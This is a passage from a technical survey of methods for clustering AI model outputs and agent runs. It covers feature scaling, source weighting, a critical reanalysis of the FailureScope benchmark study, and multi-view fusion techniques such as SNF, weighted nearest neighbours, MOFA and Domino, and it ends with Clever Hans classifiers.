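Jiang and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders do not learn to give similar texts similar features. On tweets with known sentiment and emotion labels, neither the autoencoder features nor ordinary embeddings recovered the labelled groups.

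### The full text or a summary

An agent's run can be too long for an embedding model, and much of it may be routine, so one solution is to embed a summary. *FileGram* (2026), which studies how agents work with files, uses a language model to divide each run into two to five episodes and summarise them. It then embeds the summaries and uses them to cluster the episodes.

A summary keeps only what the summariser treats as important. *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tested how summarising texts before clustering affects the clusters, using two collections with known categories. It compared the clusters with the categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. Summaries scored lower than full texts in seven of eight comparisons. With OpenAI's embeddings, the index fell from 0.59 to 0.53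 on the first collection and from 0.79 to 0.71 on the second. With the small model Falcon-7b, it fell from 0.39 to 0.03 on the first collection.

Current models probably write better summaries than these older ones, but with a model of any age, clusters can become tighter and less accurate. When LLaMA-2 summarised the second collection, the silhouette rose from 0.137 to 0.548 while the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.21 to 0.04. This may be because poor summaries repeat the same few phrases, which makes unrelated texts look alike. An analyst with no known categories couldn't calculate the Rand index and would see only the improved silhouette.

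### Categories, counts and gaps

Counts and durations often include a few very large values, so analysts commonly take their logarithms. On a base-10 scale, runs of 1, 10 and 1,000 seconds become 0, 1 and 3, which puts the longest run much closer to the others.

Numbering tools 1, 2 and 3 would place the first tool closer to the second than to the third for no reason. One-hot coding avoids this by giving each tool its own yes-or-no column, so any two runs that each use one tool, but not the same one, are equally far apart.

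Standardising the columns, which means subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, changes those distances. If half the runs use a tool, its column has a variance of 0.25 and adds 1/0.25, or 4, to the squared distance between a run that uses the tool and one that doesn't. If only 1% of the runs use it, the variance is 0.0099 and the column adds about 101. A rare tool can pull a handful of runs away from all the others, which is helpful if the tool matters but misleading if its name is only a logging error.

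Missing entries are hard to handle because they can have different causes. A tool's response time may be missing because the software failed to record it, or because the run used no tool. Filling the gap with zero would treat the tool as instantaneous. Filling it with the column's average gives every affected run the same value, which makes those runs look more alike than they are. An extra column that marks the gaps distinguishes filled values from recorded ones, but then the algorithm may group runs by what is missing.

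Some columns reveal the outcome being studied. *Divergent Paths* compares successful and failed runs, so it removes the last step of every run on a medical test, which contains the final diagnosis the agent is graded on.

### Why large columns and large sources dominate

Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over the columns, so a column with a wide spread counts for more. Activations often include a few such columns, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. In one layer of the language model XLNet, one of 768 activations accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. When they removed the most dominant activation from a late layer of BERT, the similarities computed without it explained only about 5% of the variance in the original similarities. The dominant activations were not the ones that most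 affected the models' predictions, so a clustering based on them could miss most of what the models were doing.

Those models are old, but *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the same pattern in every transformer it examined, with a few dimensions 10 to 100 times larger than the median. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the columns. Wang and colleagues instead cut off extreme values and then scale each list of activations to length 1.

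Standardising corrects for differences in scale between columns, but not for one source having more columns than another. Suppose a table has 4,096 activation columns and 8 metadata columns, all standardised. Each column has a variance of 1, so the expected squared difference between two random cases is 2 per column. The activations contribute 8,192 to the expected squared distance and the metadata 16, so the activations supply 99.8% of it. Clustering the table is therefore almost the same as clustering the activations alone.

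The usual remedy is to divide every column by the square root of the number of columns in its source. Each source then contributes 2 on average. The analyst can also add a weight w between 0 and 1:

d² = w × d²(activations)/4,096 + (1 − w) × d²(metadata)/8

A weight of one half does not give the activations and metadata equal influence on the clusters. Clustering depends on which cases are closer together than others, so the influence of each kind of data depends on how much its distances vary from pair to pair. Suppose all the columns are independent and follow bell curves. After scaling, the squared distance in the activations has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.044, because thousands of independent differences average out. The squared distance in the metadata also has a mean of 2, but its standard deviation is 1. With equal weights, the metadata supply 99.8% of the variance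 in the combined squared distances, which reverses the original problem.

Equalising the variation would require giving the activations 22.6 times the weight of the metadata, and they would then account for 96% of the average squared distance. Real activations are correlated, so the imbalance is usually smaller. If they vary along about 50 independent directions, for example, the standard deviation is 0.4 instead of 0.044.

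Equal weight therefore has at least two reasonable definitions, and they give different answers. Neither reflects which source is more relevant to the behaviour under study. An analyst who knew the true groups could pick the weight that produces the fewest errors, but when the groups are unknown the choice is a judgement, so it is best to try several weights and report how the clusters change. The next section covers methods that avoid a single table, such as clustering each source separately first.

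### An example: tasks that the same models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses weighted concatenation to look for sets of test tasks that the same models fail, even if the tasks come from different benchmarks. Each case is a task, and the table combines its text with a record of which models passed it.

Saban collected 2,664 tasks in maths, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, with results for 18 models. The clustering used the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four stronger models had failed. Each task has a text embedding, t, and a list of 18 pass/fail results, b. Saban scaled both to length 1 and joined them end to end:

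z = [α × t, (1 − α) × b]

The chosen weights were α = 0.1 for the text and 0.9 for the results. Squared distance depends on the squares of these weights, 0.01 and 0.81, so the text has about 1.2% of the total weight, not 10%. UMAP, which tries to preserve which cases are neighbours, then reduced the combined list to 30 columns. HDBSCAN formed the clusters, and a language model named them.

Saban tried six weights:

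| α | Text's share of squared weight | Silhouette | Clusters | Clusters spanning several benchmarks | Tasks left unclustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.21 | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.119 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 15.5% | 0.28 | 14 | 78.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.15 | 12 | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 84.5% | 0.08 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.09 | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% |

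The results do support one of Saban's main points. When pass/fail records dominate, most clusters include tasks from several benchmarks, and when text dominates, most do not.

Saban writes that the silhouette score determined the choice of α = 0.1, but α = 0.3 had the highest score, and even the pass/fail results alone scored higher than α = 0.1. The chosen weight left the fewest tasks unclustered, which could be a good reason to prefer it, but Saban doesn't give this as the reason. Silhouette scores at different weights are also hard to compare, because the weight changes the distances used to calculate them.

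The figure of 25 clusters is also doubtful. No whole number out of 25 gives 86.7%, but 13 out of 15 does, and Saban mentions an earlier version with 15 clusters. A separate check found only 7 to 10 clusters before a final step that splits very large ones, and the one split Saban describes would add only one more. A rerun of the main analysis produced 23 clusters.

### How the gaps shape the clusters

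Twelve of the 18 models come from a public archive that has no results for the two programming benchmarks or the instruction-following one. The pass/fail table is missing 55.2% of its entries. Saban filled each gap with that model's average.

As a result, 626 of the 1,253 tasks have the same twelve filled-in values before scaling. If the other six models all failed two programming tasks, those tasks have identical pass/fail rows, however different the tasks are. Some clusters may therefore reflect which benchmarks the archive covers rather than which abilities the models lack.

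Saban states that filling the gaps with averages substantially improves the clustering. The reported silhouettes point the other way:

| Treatment of gaps | Silhouette | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the model | 0.119 | 25 |
| No filling | 0.562 | 13 |
| One half | 0.680 | 14 |
| Zero | 0.774 | 10 |
| Average for the task | 0.775 | 10 |

The high scores don't prove that the other treatments are better. Filling every gap with zero, for instance, makes incomplete rows more alike, which may be what raises the silhouette score. But the treatment of missing data changed the score far more than the relative weight of the sources did, so it deserves at least as much attention.

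The recorded failures also need checking. At least one of the four stronger models failed 491 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of mostly basic Python problems. In a cluster about business governance, the older Llama-3 70B failed 7% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 failed 96%. Selecting tasks that the stronger models failed exaggerates such gaps, but a scoring fault probably also contributes. Finding that fault through clustering would be useful, though the clusters would then show errors in the test and not weaknesses in the models.

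### Do the clusters predict anything about a new model?

Saban also tested the clusters on models that were not used to form them. For each of the 18 models, Saban rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, then ranked them from the remaining model's weakest to its strongest, using that model's results on a small sample of tasks. Kendall's tau compares this ranking with the one based on all the tasks. It is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed.

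| Tasks sampled | Spread over the clusters | Random | Spread over the benchmarks | Most informative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 250 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

With 50 tasks, sampling from every cluster works much better than random sampling. With 100 or more, spreading the sample across the benchmarks works slightly better and requires no clustering.

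The comparison also favours Saban's method because the goal is to rank these particular clusters, and the rival methods choose tasks without knowing the clusters. Saban's method is supposed to take at least three tasks from each cluster, which would require 75 tasks for 25 clusters. So either the rebuilt versions had fewer clusters or the sampling at 50 tasks didn't follow this rule.

A second test was to predict whether the remaining model would fail more than half the tasks in a cluster, without running it on any of them. Copying the results of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. A variant that used the five most similar models averaged 0.84, but its results ranged from 0.51 (about chance) for Yi-34B to 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini. It did best on the six models that Saban ran directly and scored with his own software, four from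 OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Some of the success could therefore come from similarities between models from the same developer, or from shared scoring errors.

These tests suggest that failures on one model carry some information about failures on another. They do not show that combining sources helped, because Saban does not report either test for clusters based on the pass/fail results alone.

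### Two checks that are too easy to pass

Saban ran a permutation test to show that a silhouette as low as 0.119 still reflects real structure. The test kept the cluster labels fixed, shuffled each model's results among the tasks, and recalculated the silhouette. The average over 1,000 shuffles was −0.085, and no shuffle reached 0.140, the silhouette of the unshuffled data in the rerun.

This test is flawed because HDBSCAN had fitted those labels to the unshuffled data. If 1,000 answers had lengths spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 tokens, they would contain no clusters, but k-means with two clusters would still split them at 500 and achieve an average silhouette of 0.63. Shuffling the lengths while keeping the labels would lower the silhouette to about 0. The original data would then score higher than essentially every shuffle, and the test would appear to confirm two clusters that do not exist.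 A fair version would cluster each shuffled dataset afresh, as a later section explains. Saban did not do this because repeating the clustering 1,000 times would have taken too much computing.

Shuffling the results also scatters the filled-in values among the tasks, so clusters that came purely from gaps in the archive would pass this test too.

For the second check, Saban resampled the tasks 50 times and clustered each sample. The groupings agreed almost perfectly, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99. But Saban kept the combined embedding fixed, so the check tests only the choice of tasks, not the choice of models, the weight or the treatment of gaps. Changing the treatment of gaps alone changed the number of clusters from 25 to 10. Saban leaves resampling the models to future work.

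### A high silhouette from five columns

Saban also applied the method to 363 conversational tasks and five models. This time the clustering used only pass/fail results, so it did not test combining sources. It produced six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.92 and left about 26% of the tasks unclustered.

That score is much less impressive than it looks, because scores near 1 are easy to obtain from such a table even if the models' failures are unrelated. Five pass/fail results can form only 2⁵, or 32, different rows, so many of the 363 tasks must have identical rows. If a task's row matches every other row in its cluster, its average distance to them is 0 and its silhouette is 1.

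The largest cluster contains 162 tasks that all five models failed, most of them late in a conversation. Another contains 42 tasks that every model passed. A third contains 21 tasks that only GPT-5.4 failed, which Saban attributes to a probable fault in the testing software.

The more interesting differences between models appear in small clusters. In one with 10 tasks, only DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded, which Saban treats as a hypothesis for a larger study. In another with 11, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% of the time and the other models 85% to 100%. Eleven tasks are too few to establish that Sonnet is more resilient, because the reported confidence intervals, 40.0% to 91.5% and 74.1% to 100%, overlap. Saban calls the difference real on the grounds that they do not overlap.

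## Combining sources through separate groupings, similarity graphs or shared factors

In a joined table, the weight on each source and the treatment of gaps can change the clusters completely, as Saban's results showed. Other methods keep the sources separate for longer. *Mixture of multilayer stochastic block models for multiview clustering* (De Santiago, Szafranski and Ambroise, 2024) sorts methods by when they combine the sources. Early fusion merges the data before clustering, as a joined table does. Intermediate fusion combines the sources inside the clustering algorithm. Late fusion clusters each source separately and then merges the groupings. *Fast Multi-view Clustering via Ensembles* (Huang, Wang and Lai, 2022) instead uses "early fusion" for methods that fit one model to all the sources.

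### Clustering each source first

Late fusion allows a different algorithm for each source, such as k-means for embeddings and something else for tool names. Suppose an analyst has clustered six answers, A to F, three times:

| Source | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| Activations | A, B | C, D, E, F |
| Metadata | A, B, D | C, E, F |

Consensus clustering looks for one grouping that represents all three. It usually starts by counting how many of the groupings put each pair together:

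| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

The analyst then clusters this matrix. A simple rule is to link every pair with a count of at least 2 and treat each connected set as a cluster. This puts A and B in one cluster and C, D, E and F in the other. C and D have a count of only 1, but they share a cluster because both are linked to E and F.

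C's wording resembles that of A and B, while its activations resemble those of D, E and F. The majority vote hides this mismatch in the merged result, which matters if the analyst is looking for similarly worded answers that come from different computations.

Crossing the three groupings instead would keep C visible. It gives four groups: A and B, E and F, C alone, and D alone. The drawback is that crossing produces more groups, and smaller ones.

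Averaging does even worse with the 400 answers sorted by stated and internal confidence. Two answers score 1 if they share both values, ½ if they share one and 0 if they share neither. To group the answers whose stated and internal confidence disagree, an analyst would need to join "sure" answers with low internal confidence to "unsure" answers with high internal confidence. These pairs share neither value, so they score 0. Crossing at least returns the four combinations intact.

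A plain average also gives a noisy source the same weight as a good one. Suppose 100 answers fall into two true groups of 50. Two sources recover the groups perfectly, and three others split the answers into random halves. A pair of answers from different groups gets no votes from the good sources, so it reaches a majority of three only if all three random sources put it together, which happens with a probability of about 1/8. There are 2,500 pairs across the two groups, so roughly 310 are falsely linked, and under the linking rule a single false link merges the groups. Comparing average counts is safer, because pairs from the same group average 3.5 votes and pairs from different groups average 1.5.

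De Santiago and colleagues replace the plain vote with a probability model that assumes the sources come in a few types. If one case belongs to final cluster k and another to final cluster l, a source of type s groups them together with probability α(k, l, s). One type of source may thus fail to distinguish two clusters that another type separates. If a source groups the cases at random, α can be the same for every pair of clusters, and that source then has no influence on the result.

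Their model still assigns each case to exactly one cluster across all sources. Their proof that the data determine the model's parameters also assumes at least twice as many sources as clusters, so even two clusters would require four sources, and each answer has only three records. An analyst could create more sources by clustering each record at several settings, but the extra groupings would largely repeat the same evidence.

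The matrix of pairs grows quickly: 100,000 answers make about 5 billion pairs. Wang, Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Late Fusion Multi-View Clustering via Global and Local Alignment Maximization*, avoid it by matching the clusters themselves. This takes some care, because cluster 1 in one source may correspond to cluster 3 in another, and k clusters can be numbered in k! ways. Their method computes

B = β₁H₁W₁ + β₂H₂W₂ + …

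where H records which cases belong to which cluster in one source, W rearranges those clusters to fit the common grouping, and β is a weight that the method learns for the source. It then clusters the rows of B. The method explicitly assumes that the groupings from different sources should be consistent, so it is a poor choice for finding disagreement.

### Similarity Network Fusion

A finished grouping records whether two cases ended up together, but not how similar they were. Similarity Network Fusion (SNF) keeps the similarities. Bo Wang and colleagues published it in 2014 as a way to find subtypes of cancer, with patients as the cases.

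SNF first builds a network for each source, with a link between every two cases. *A metagene based similarity network fusion approach for multi-omics data integration* gives the strength of a link as

W(a, b) = exp(−d² / (μ × ε))

Here d is the distance between cases a and b, μ is a setting, usually 0.5, and ε is the mean of three numbers: the average distance from a to its neighbours, the average distance from b to its neighbours, and d itself. Dividing by ε adjusts for how crowded the region around the two cases is. If d and both averages are 2, the link strength is exp(−4), or about 0.02. If d is still 2 but both averages are 5, the strength rises to exp(−2), or about 0.14, because a distance of 2 is small in a sparse region.

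The next step prepares two versions of each network, which *Inferring microRNA-Environmental Factor Interactions Based on Multiple Biological Information Fusion* sets out. The global version, P, includes all cases. It gives each case a similarity of ½ to itself and divides the other ½ among the remaining cases in proportion to W. The local version, S, keeps only the nearest neighbours of each case and scales their similarities to add up to 1. For two sources, the algorithm then repeats these updates:

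- new P₁ = S₁ × P₂ × S₁ᵀ
- new P₂ = S₂ × P₁ × S₂ᵀ

Suppose similarity network fusion (SNF) is combining two sources, wording and activations. The new wording similarity of two answers is the average activation similarity between the first answer's neighbours and the second's, with the neighbours chosen by wording. If each answer has two equally weighted neighbours, and the four activation similarities between the two pairs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the new wording similarity is 0.2. After several rounds the wording and activation networks resemble each other, and SNF averages them.

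The result is a network, which the analyst still has to divide into clusters, for example by spectral clustering. As Chao and colleagues describe it, the algorithm rescales the links by how well connected each case is, then computes the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. These give each case a short list of coordinates, and the algorithm runs k-means on those. Spectral clustering can find elongated or curved clusters that k-means would split if run on the original data.

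SNF can keep a group that has strong links in only one source. According to *Understanding Genotype-Phenotype Effects in Cancer via Network Approaches*, links that are strong in at least one network spread to the others, while weak links disappear. Losing the weak links removes noise, but it could also remove a rare behaviour whose instances are only loosely alike. SNF also has no basis for joining the two kinds of disagreeing answer, because they differ in both wording and activations.

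The update rule contains no measure of a source's quality. Random links in a noisy source tend to fade because the other network doesn't support them, but the noisy network still makes up half of the final average. SNF also needs the same cases in every source, as *More Is Better* points out, so an agent run with no timing data would have to be left out or given invented values. *NEMO* presents a later method for cancer data that was designed for such partial data, and tests it on datasets with some measurements removed.

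SNF's clusters can match clinical differences between patients. *Multi-omics Data Integration, Interpretation, and Its Application* describes an SNF analysis of 215 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, based on gene activity, DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) and microRNA (short molecules that regulate genes). The smallest of three clusters matched a known subtype with younger patients and a better outlook. Another contained patients who had responded to the drug temozolomide.

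### Weighting the sources case by case

A single weight for each source may be too crude, since response time, for example, might be very informative about runs that call tools but barely informative about short answers. *Integrated analysis of multimodal single-cell data* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) introduced weighted nearest neighbours, which learns separate source weights for every case. The cases in that paper were individual cells, and the sources were usually RNA (a record of which genes are active) and cell-surface proteins.

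With wording and activations as the two sources, the method would work as follows:

1. Reduce each source to a short list of numbers per answer, and find each answer's 20 nearest neighbours in each source.
2. Predict the answer's wording numbers twice, once by averaging those of its wording neighbours and once by averaging those of its activation neighbours. Do the same for its activation numbers.
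3. Turn each prediction error d into a score between 0 and 1, θ = exp(−max(d − d₁, 0) / (σ − d₁)). Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour in the source being predicted. The scale σ is the average distance to the 20 answers that share the fewest neighbours with this one while still sharing some.
4. For each source, divide the score of its own neighbours by the score of the other source's neighbours. Call the ratio s. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
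5. Set the weight of wording to e^s(wording) / (e^s(wording) + e^s(activations)), and give the rest to activations.
6. Use these weights to average the two similarities between the answer and its possible neighbours, and keep the most similar ones.

Suppose d₁ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4 in both sources. The wording neighbours predict the answer's wording with an error of 0.25, which scores 0.78, and the activation neighbours predict it with an error of 0.375, which scores 0.42. The ratio for wording is therefore 1.87. If both sets of neighbours predict the activations equally well, the ratio for activations is 1. Wording then gets a weight of 0.70 and activations 0.30.

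The weights can exclude a noisy source. If the activations were pure noise, the activation neighbours would be random answers. They might predict the wording with an error of 1, which scores only 0.02, so the ratio for wording would rise to about 42 and its weight to almost exactly 1. When Hao and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to their protein data, the protein weights fell to 0 for every type of cell.

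However, two good sources that contain unrelated information also predict each other badly. Both ratios are then high, and the exponential exaggerates small differences between them. Ratios of 8 and 10, for example, give weights of 0.12 and 0.88, even if neither source is noisy. The method could therefore give almost no weight to one source when the two complement each other best.

In a test on 8,617 cells from umbilical cord blood, the researchers counted links between two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8 T cells, which should not be neighbours. The protein network had the fewest such links, 12, compared with 20 in the combined network and 944 in the RNA network. RNA could separate dendritic cells, another kind of immune cell, from the rest, but proteins could not, because the experiment had no suitable protein marker for them. The combined network preserved both distinctions.

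Another dataset paired RNA with a measure of which stretches of DNA are open. Its counts were 984 for RNA, 373 for open DNA and 322 for the combination. The cell labels in these analyses came from clustering the combined network, so the comparison probably favours the combination.

Combining sources can also reveal groups that neither source shows alone. Hao and colleagues report some among 30,672 bone marrow cells with 25 measured proteins, where neither source alone had the statistical power to identify them. These groups are jointly visible by the earlier definition. The same paper reports a new group of mouse skin cells that doesn't meet this definition, because it also forms a cluster in the DNA data alone.

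The researchers also checked two of their groups of T cells on fresh blood samples. They sorted the cells by the protein markers that the analysis had suggested, and found the expected gene activity. This is much stronger evidence than a good score on the data that produced the clusters.

*Simultaneous trimodal single-cell measurement of transcripts, epitopes, and chromatin accessibility using TEA-seq* extends the method to three or more sources. It compares each source's neighbours with those of the other source that predicts it best. The resulting ratio is close to 1 for a source that nearly duplicates another and high for a source that no other can predict.

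### Separating shared from source-specific variation

Neighbour-based methods show which cases are alike but not what they have in common. Factor methods describe each case by a few underlying quantities and show which columns reflect those quantities.

**Canonical correlation analysis**, or CCA, is the oldest of these methods and underlies the theorem of Chaudhuri and colleagues. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns in one source, a·x, and a weighted sum of the columns in the other, b·y, that correlate as strongly as possible:

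maximise cov(a·x, b·y) / √(var(a·x) × var(b·y))

It then looks for a second pair of sums unrelated to the first, and so on. Suppose each source has four columns, and every column is the same hidden signal plus its own noise, with the signal and the noise each having variance 1. A single column from one source has a correlation of 0.5 with a single column from the other. Averaging the four columns in each source cuts the noise variance to ¼ and raises the correlation between the two averages to 1/1.25, or 0.8.

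CCA discards any structure that appears in only one source, however prominent it is. Pairing a good source with pure noise is therefore worse than using the good source alone, because none of its structure correlates with the noise and CCA has no basis for keeping any of it. CCA also finds nothing in the confidence example, where the covariance between the two sources is 0.

It also finds spurious correlations when there are too many columns. With 500 answers and 4,000 activations, some weighted sum of the activations will normally reproduce any column of metadata exactly, even one filled with random numbers. With only 50 activations, a random column would still reach a correlation of about 0.32 on the answers used for the fit. An analyst should reduce the number of columns first, then measure the correlation on other answers.

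**Multi-Omics Factor Analysis**, or MOFA, keeps both shared and source-specific variation. Argelaguet, Velten and colleagues (2018), in *Multi‐Omics Factor Analysis*, model the table for each source m as

Yₘ = Z × Wₘᵀ + noise

Z contains each case's value on each factor and is common to all sources. Wₘ contains the weight of each factor on each column of source m. If an answer scores 2 on a factor that has a weight of 0.5 on response time, the model predicts a response time 1 unit above average. The fitting procedure tends to set weights to zero, both individually and for all of a factor's weights on a source together. A factor is shared if it has nonzero weights in several sources, and source-specific if it has them in only one.

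MOFA would suit metadata in some ways. It accepts continuous values, yes-or-no values and counts, and it allows cases to lack a whole source. Pure noise should end up in the noise term. But a source with far more columns than the others dominates the fit, as it does in a joined table.

Argelaguet and colleagues applied it to 200 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Their sources were mutations, gene activity, DNA methylation and the response of tumour cells to drugs, and almost 40% of the patients lacked data from at least one. They started with 25 factors and kept the 10 that explained at least 2% of the variance in some source. Together, the 10 factors explained 41% of the variance in drug response, 38% in gene activity, and 24% in each of mutations and DNA methylation. Two factors explained variance in most sources, and one only in gene activity.

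The first factor recovered an important clinical marker, which doctors treat as either present or absent. The factor agreed with the recorded marker for 176 patients, disagreed for 12 and supplied a value for 12 who had no record. Nine of the 12 disagreements looked borderline, and the other three clearly contradicted their labels. Further tests that were not used in the model confirmed that those three were unusual.

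The values of this factor were consistent with three subgroups, but also showed some signs of a continuous range. Any clustering method would divide the values into groups even if they were continuous. In a second dataset, of 87 mouse stem cells, two factors traced the cells' gradual development, while SNF and a related method could only divide the cells into subpopulations.

A third factor in the stem cells reflected the technical quality of the measurements. The same could easily happen with AI systems, where a strong factor might reflect server load or a change in the logging software. Running MOFA again without one source helps to show which sources each factor depends on. When Argelaguet and colleagues did this, they could still recover factors that were active in several sources, while other factors depended on a particular source.

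The model is linear, so it can't represent disagreement between two unrelated sources as a factor. Stated confidence and internal confidence would each get their own factor, and the answers where the two disagree would again lie at opposite corners.

### One probability model for all sources

In the standard form that Chao and colleagues give, a mixture model assumes that each case comes from one of several clusters. The probability of a case x is the sum over clusters of π × p(x | cluster), where π is the cluster's share of all cases. With several sources, the simplest version multiplies their probabilities within each cluster. Each source can have its own kind of distribution, such as a bell curve for an embedding and a list of percentages for tool names, so the sources don't need a common distance measure. A source with the same distribution in every cluster has no effect on how likely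 a case is to belong to each one.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used such a model in *Domino* to find groups of errors by image classifiers. They modelled three things about each picture: its embedding, its true label and the classifier's prediction. For each possible group, the model computes

π × p(embedding | group) × [p(label | group) × p(prediction | group)]^γ

The setting γ controls how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. Suppose a classifier calls a picture of a cat a dog, and two groups of equal size contain only pictures of cats. The embedding is twice as probable in the first group, but the classifier predicts "dog" for 10% of the first group and 60% of the second. With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, and the picture belongs to the first group with a probability of 67%. With γ = 1, the groups' relative weights are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 1 × 0.6 =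 0.6, so the picture belongs to the second group with a probability of 75%. The model can separate similar pictures that the classifier classifies differently.

The model can't put every kind of disagreement into one group because it treats label and prediction as independent within a group. If half the labels and half the predictions in a group are "cat" and the rest are "dog", this implies that the classifier is right half the time. Cats mistaken for dogs and dogs mistaken for cats would need separate groups, just as the confidence example has two corners with disagreement.

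Domino recovered 36% of 1,235 error groups known in advance, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It embedded pictures and phrases in the same space, so it could also suggest a description of each group. It dates from a period when researchers mostly studied classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but open-ended answers often have no single correct label. FailureScope has a similar aim for language models, but uses a joined table instead of a probability model. A later section covers research on whether people can make sense of such error groups.

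### When fusion beats a single source

*Understanding Genotype-Phenotype Effects in Cancer via Network Approaches* reports that Bo Wang and colleagues first used SNF to combine three types of data on five cancers. It identified subtypes and predicted survival better than analyses of a single data type.

A broader comparison by Rappoport and Shamir in 2018 was less favourable, finding that using several types of data did not always beat using one. They tested nine methods on ten cancers, again with three types of data. According to *Multiview learning for understanding functional multiomics*, three of the methods worked on a joined table, and the others included SNF and a version of CCA for several sources. Each dataset contained between 170 and 621 patients.

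According to *web-rMKL*, their scores were the number of clinical labels that were unusually common in some cluster and the significance of differences in survival between clusters. Both rely on data kept out of the clustering, so a method can't score well merely by producing compact clusters. They are still imperfect, since a real biological subtype may have no effect on survival. The equivalent for an AI system would be to keep error rates or user complaints out of the clustering and then compare the clusters on them.

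Fusion can still be useful when it only matches the best single source, because without an outcome to compare against, an analyst doesn't know which source is best. The best source may also differ from one group to the next. In the cord blood data, the combined network separated the T cells slightly less well than proteins alone, but far better than RNA alone.

Combining sources can lose clusters when it forces the sources to agree. *Reconsidering Representation Alignment for Multi-view Clustering* (Trosten, Løkse and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in neural networks, many of which align sources by training their representations to have the same distribution. Suppose wording distinguishes four kinds of answer and activations distinguish two. Without alignment, the two sources together can distinguish up to 4 × 2 = 8 combinations. If their distributions have to match perfectly, wording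 can also distinguish only two kinds, which leaves at most 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. Alignment also makes it harder to favour the better source. A simple network without alignment matched or outperformed the leading methods of the time.

Rappoport, Safra and Shamir (2020), in *MONET*, also drop the requirement that sources agree, in their case by looking for groups that may be distinct in only some of the sources. Most methods assume the same structure in all of them. They report that MONET compares favourably with other methods on simulated data, images and ten cancer datasets. MONET's assumption is more plausible for AI systems, where a loop of repeated tool calls might be obvious in the metadata and invisible in the final answer.

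When a dataset has more columns than cases, as activations often do, intermediate fusion may help even with a single source. *Multi-view mid fusion* (Houthuys, 2025) splits the columns of one dataset into several artificial sources and compares early, intermediate and late fusion. Intermediate fusion did best overall. The simulated datasets had 210 cases and up to 2,400 columns. In one simulation, grouping columns by their correlations recovered the built-in sources perfectly, while a random split did no better than chance. Splitting activations this way would be easy to try, but a language model's activations are much more complex than data simulated from normal distributions.

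Published comparisons may also overstate the performance of methods with many settings. Huang and colleagues note that many multi-source methods need tuning for each dataset, and question whether it is legitimate to tune them with the true labels when the task is supposed to have none. An AI system's records wouldn't have those labels, so the methods could perform considerably worse on them than in the published comparisons. *COPS*, a platform for comparing such methods on disease data, was built partly to let researchers test them on their own datasets and choose by criteria such as stability.

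### Which methods researchers have tried on AI systems

The results above for SNF, weighted nearest neighbours and MOFA come from data on patients and cells, and Chaudhuri and colleagues didn't test CCA on AI systems either. Domino analysed AI systems, but they were image classifiers with known labels. The examples so far for language models are simpler. *Divergent Paths* and FailureScope joined their sources in a table, and Cho and colleagues crossed groupings by meaning with groupings by mechanism.

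The biological results may not carry over to language models. RNA and surface proteins are different molecules, and their measurements have partly separate errors, so agreement between them is informative. A language model's wording comes from its activations, and both reflect the topic of the question. Wording neighbours and activation neighbours could therefore predict each other well simply because they concern the same topic. Comparing many answers to the same question, as Cho and colleagues did, removes much of the topic's influence.

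## Answers that mean the same but are computed differently

Two answers can mean the same thing even though different parts of the question led the model to them. Researchers first clustered outputs by what led to them when studying image classifiers, which output only a label, so outputs with the same label differ only in how the model reached them.

### Horses recognised by a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers recognised horses accurately. To find out how, the researchers drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels.

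The heatmaps for one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Some heatmaps for the other, an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's horse score but barely changed the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

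The researchers noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large dataset. They then applied spectral clustering to the heatmaps and called the procedure Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It sorted the older model's horse pictures into four clusters:

- a horse and rider
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- a source tag in a portrait-format picture
- a source tag in a landscape-format picture

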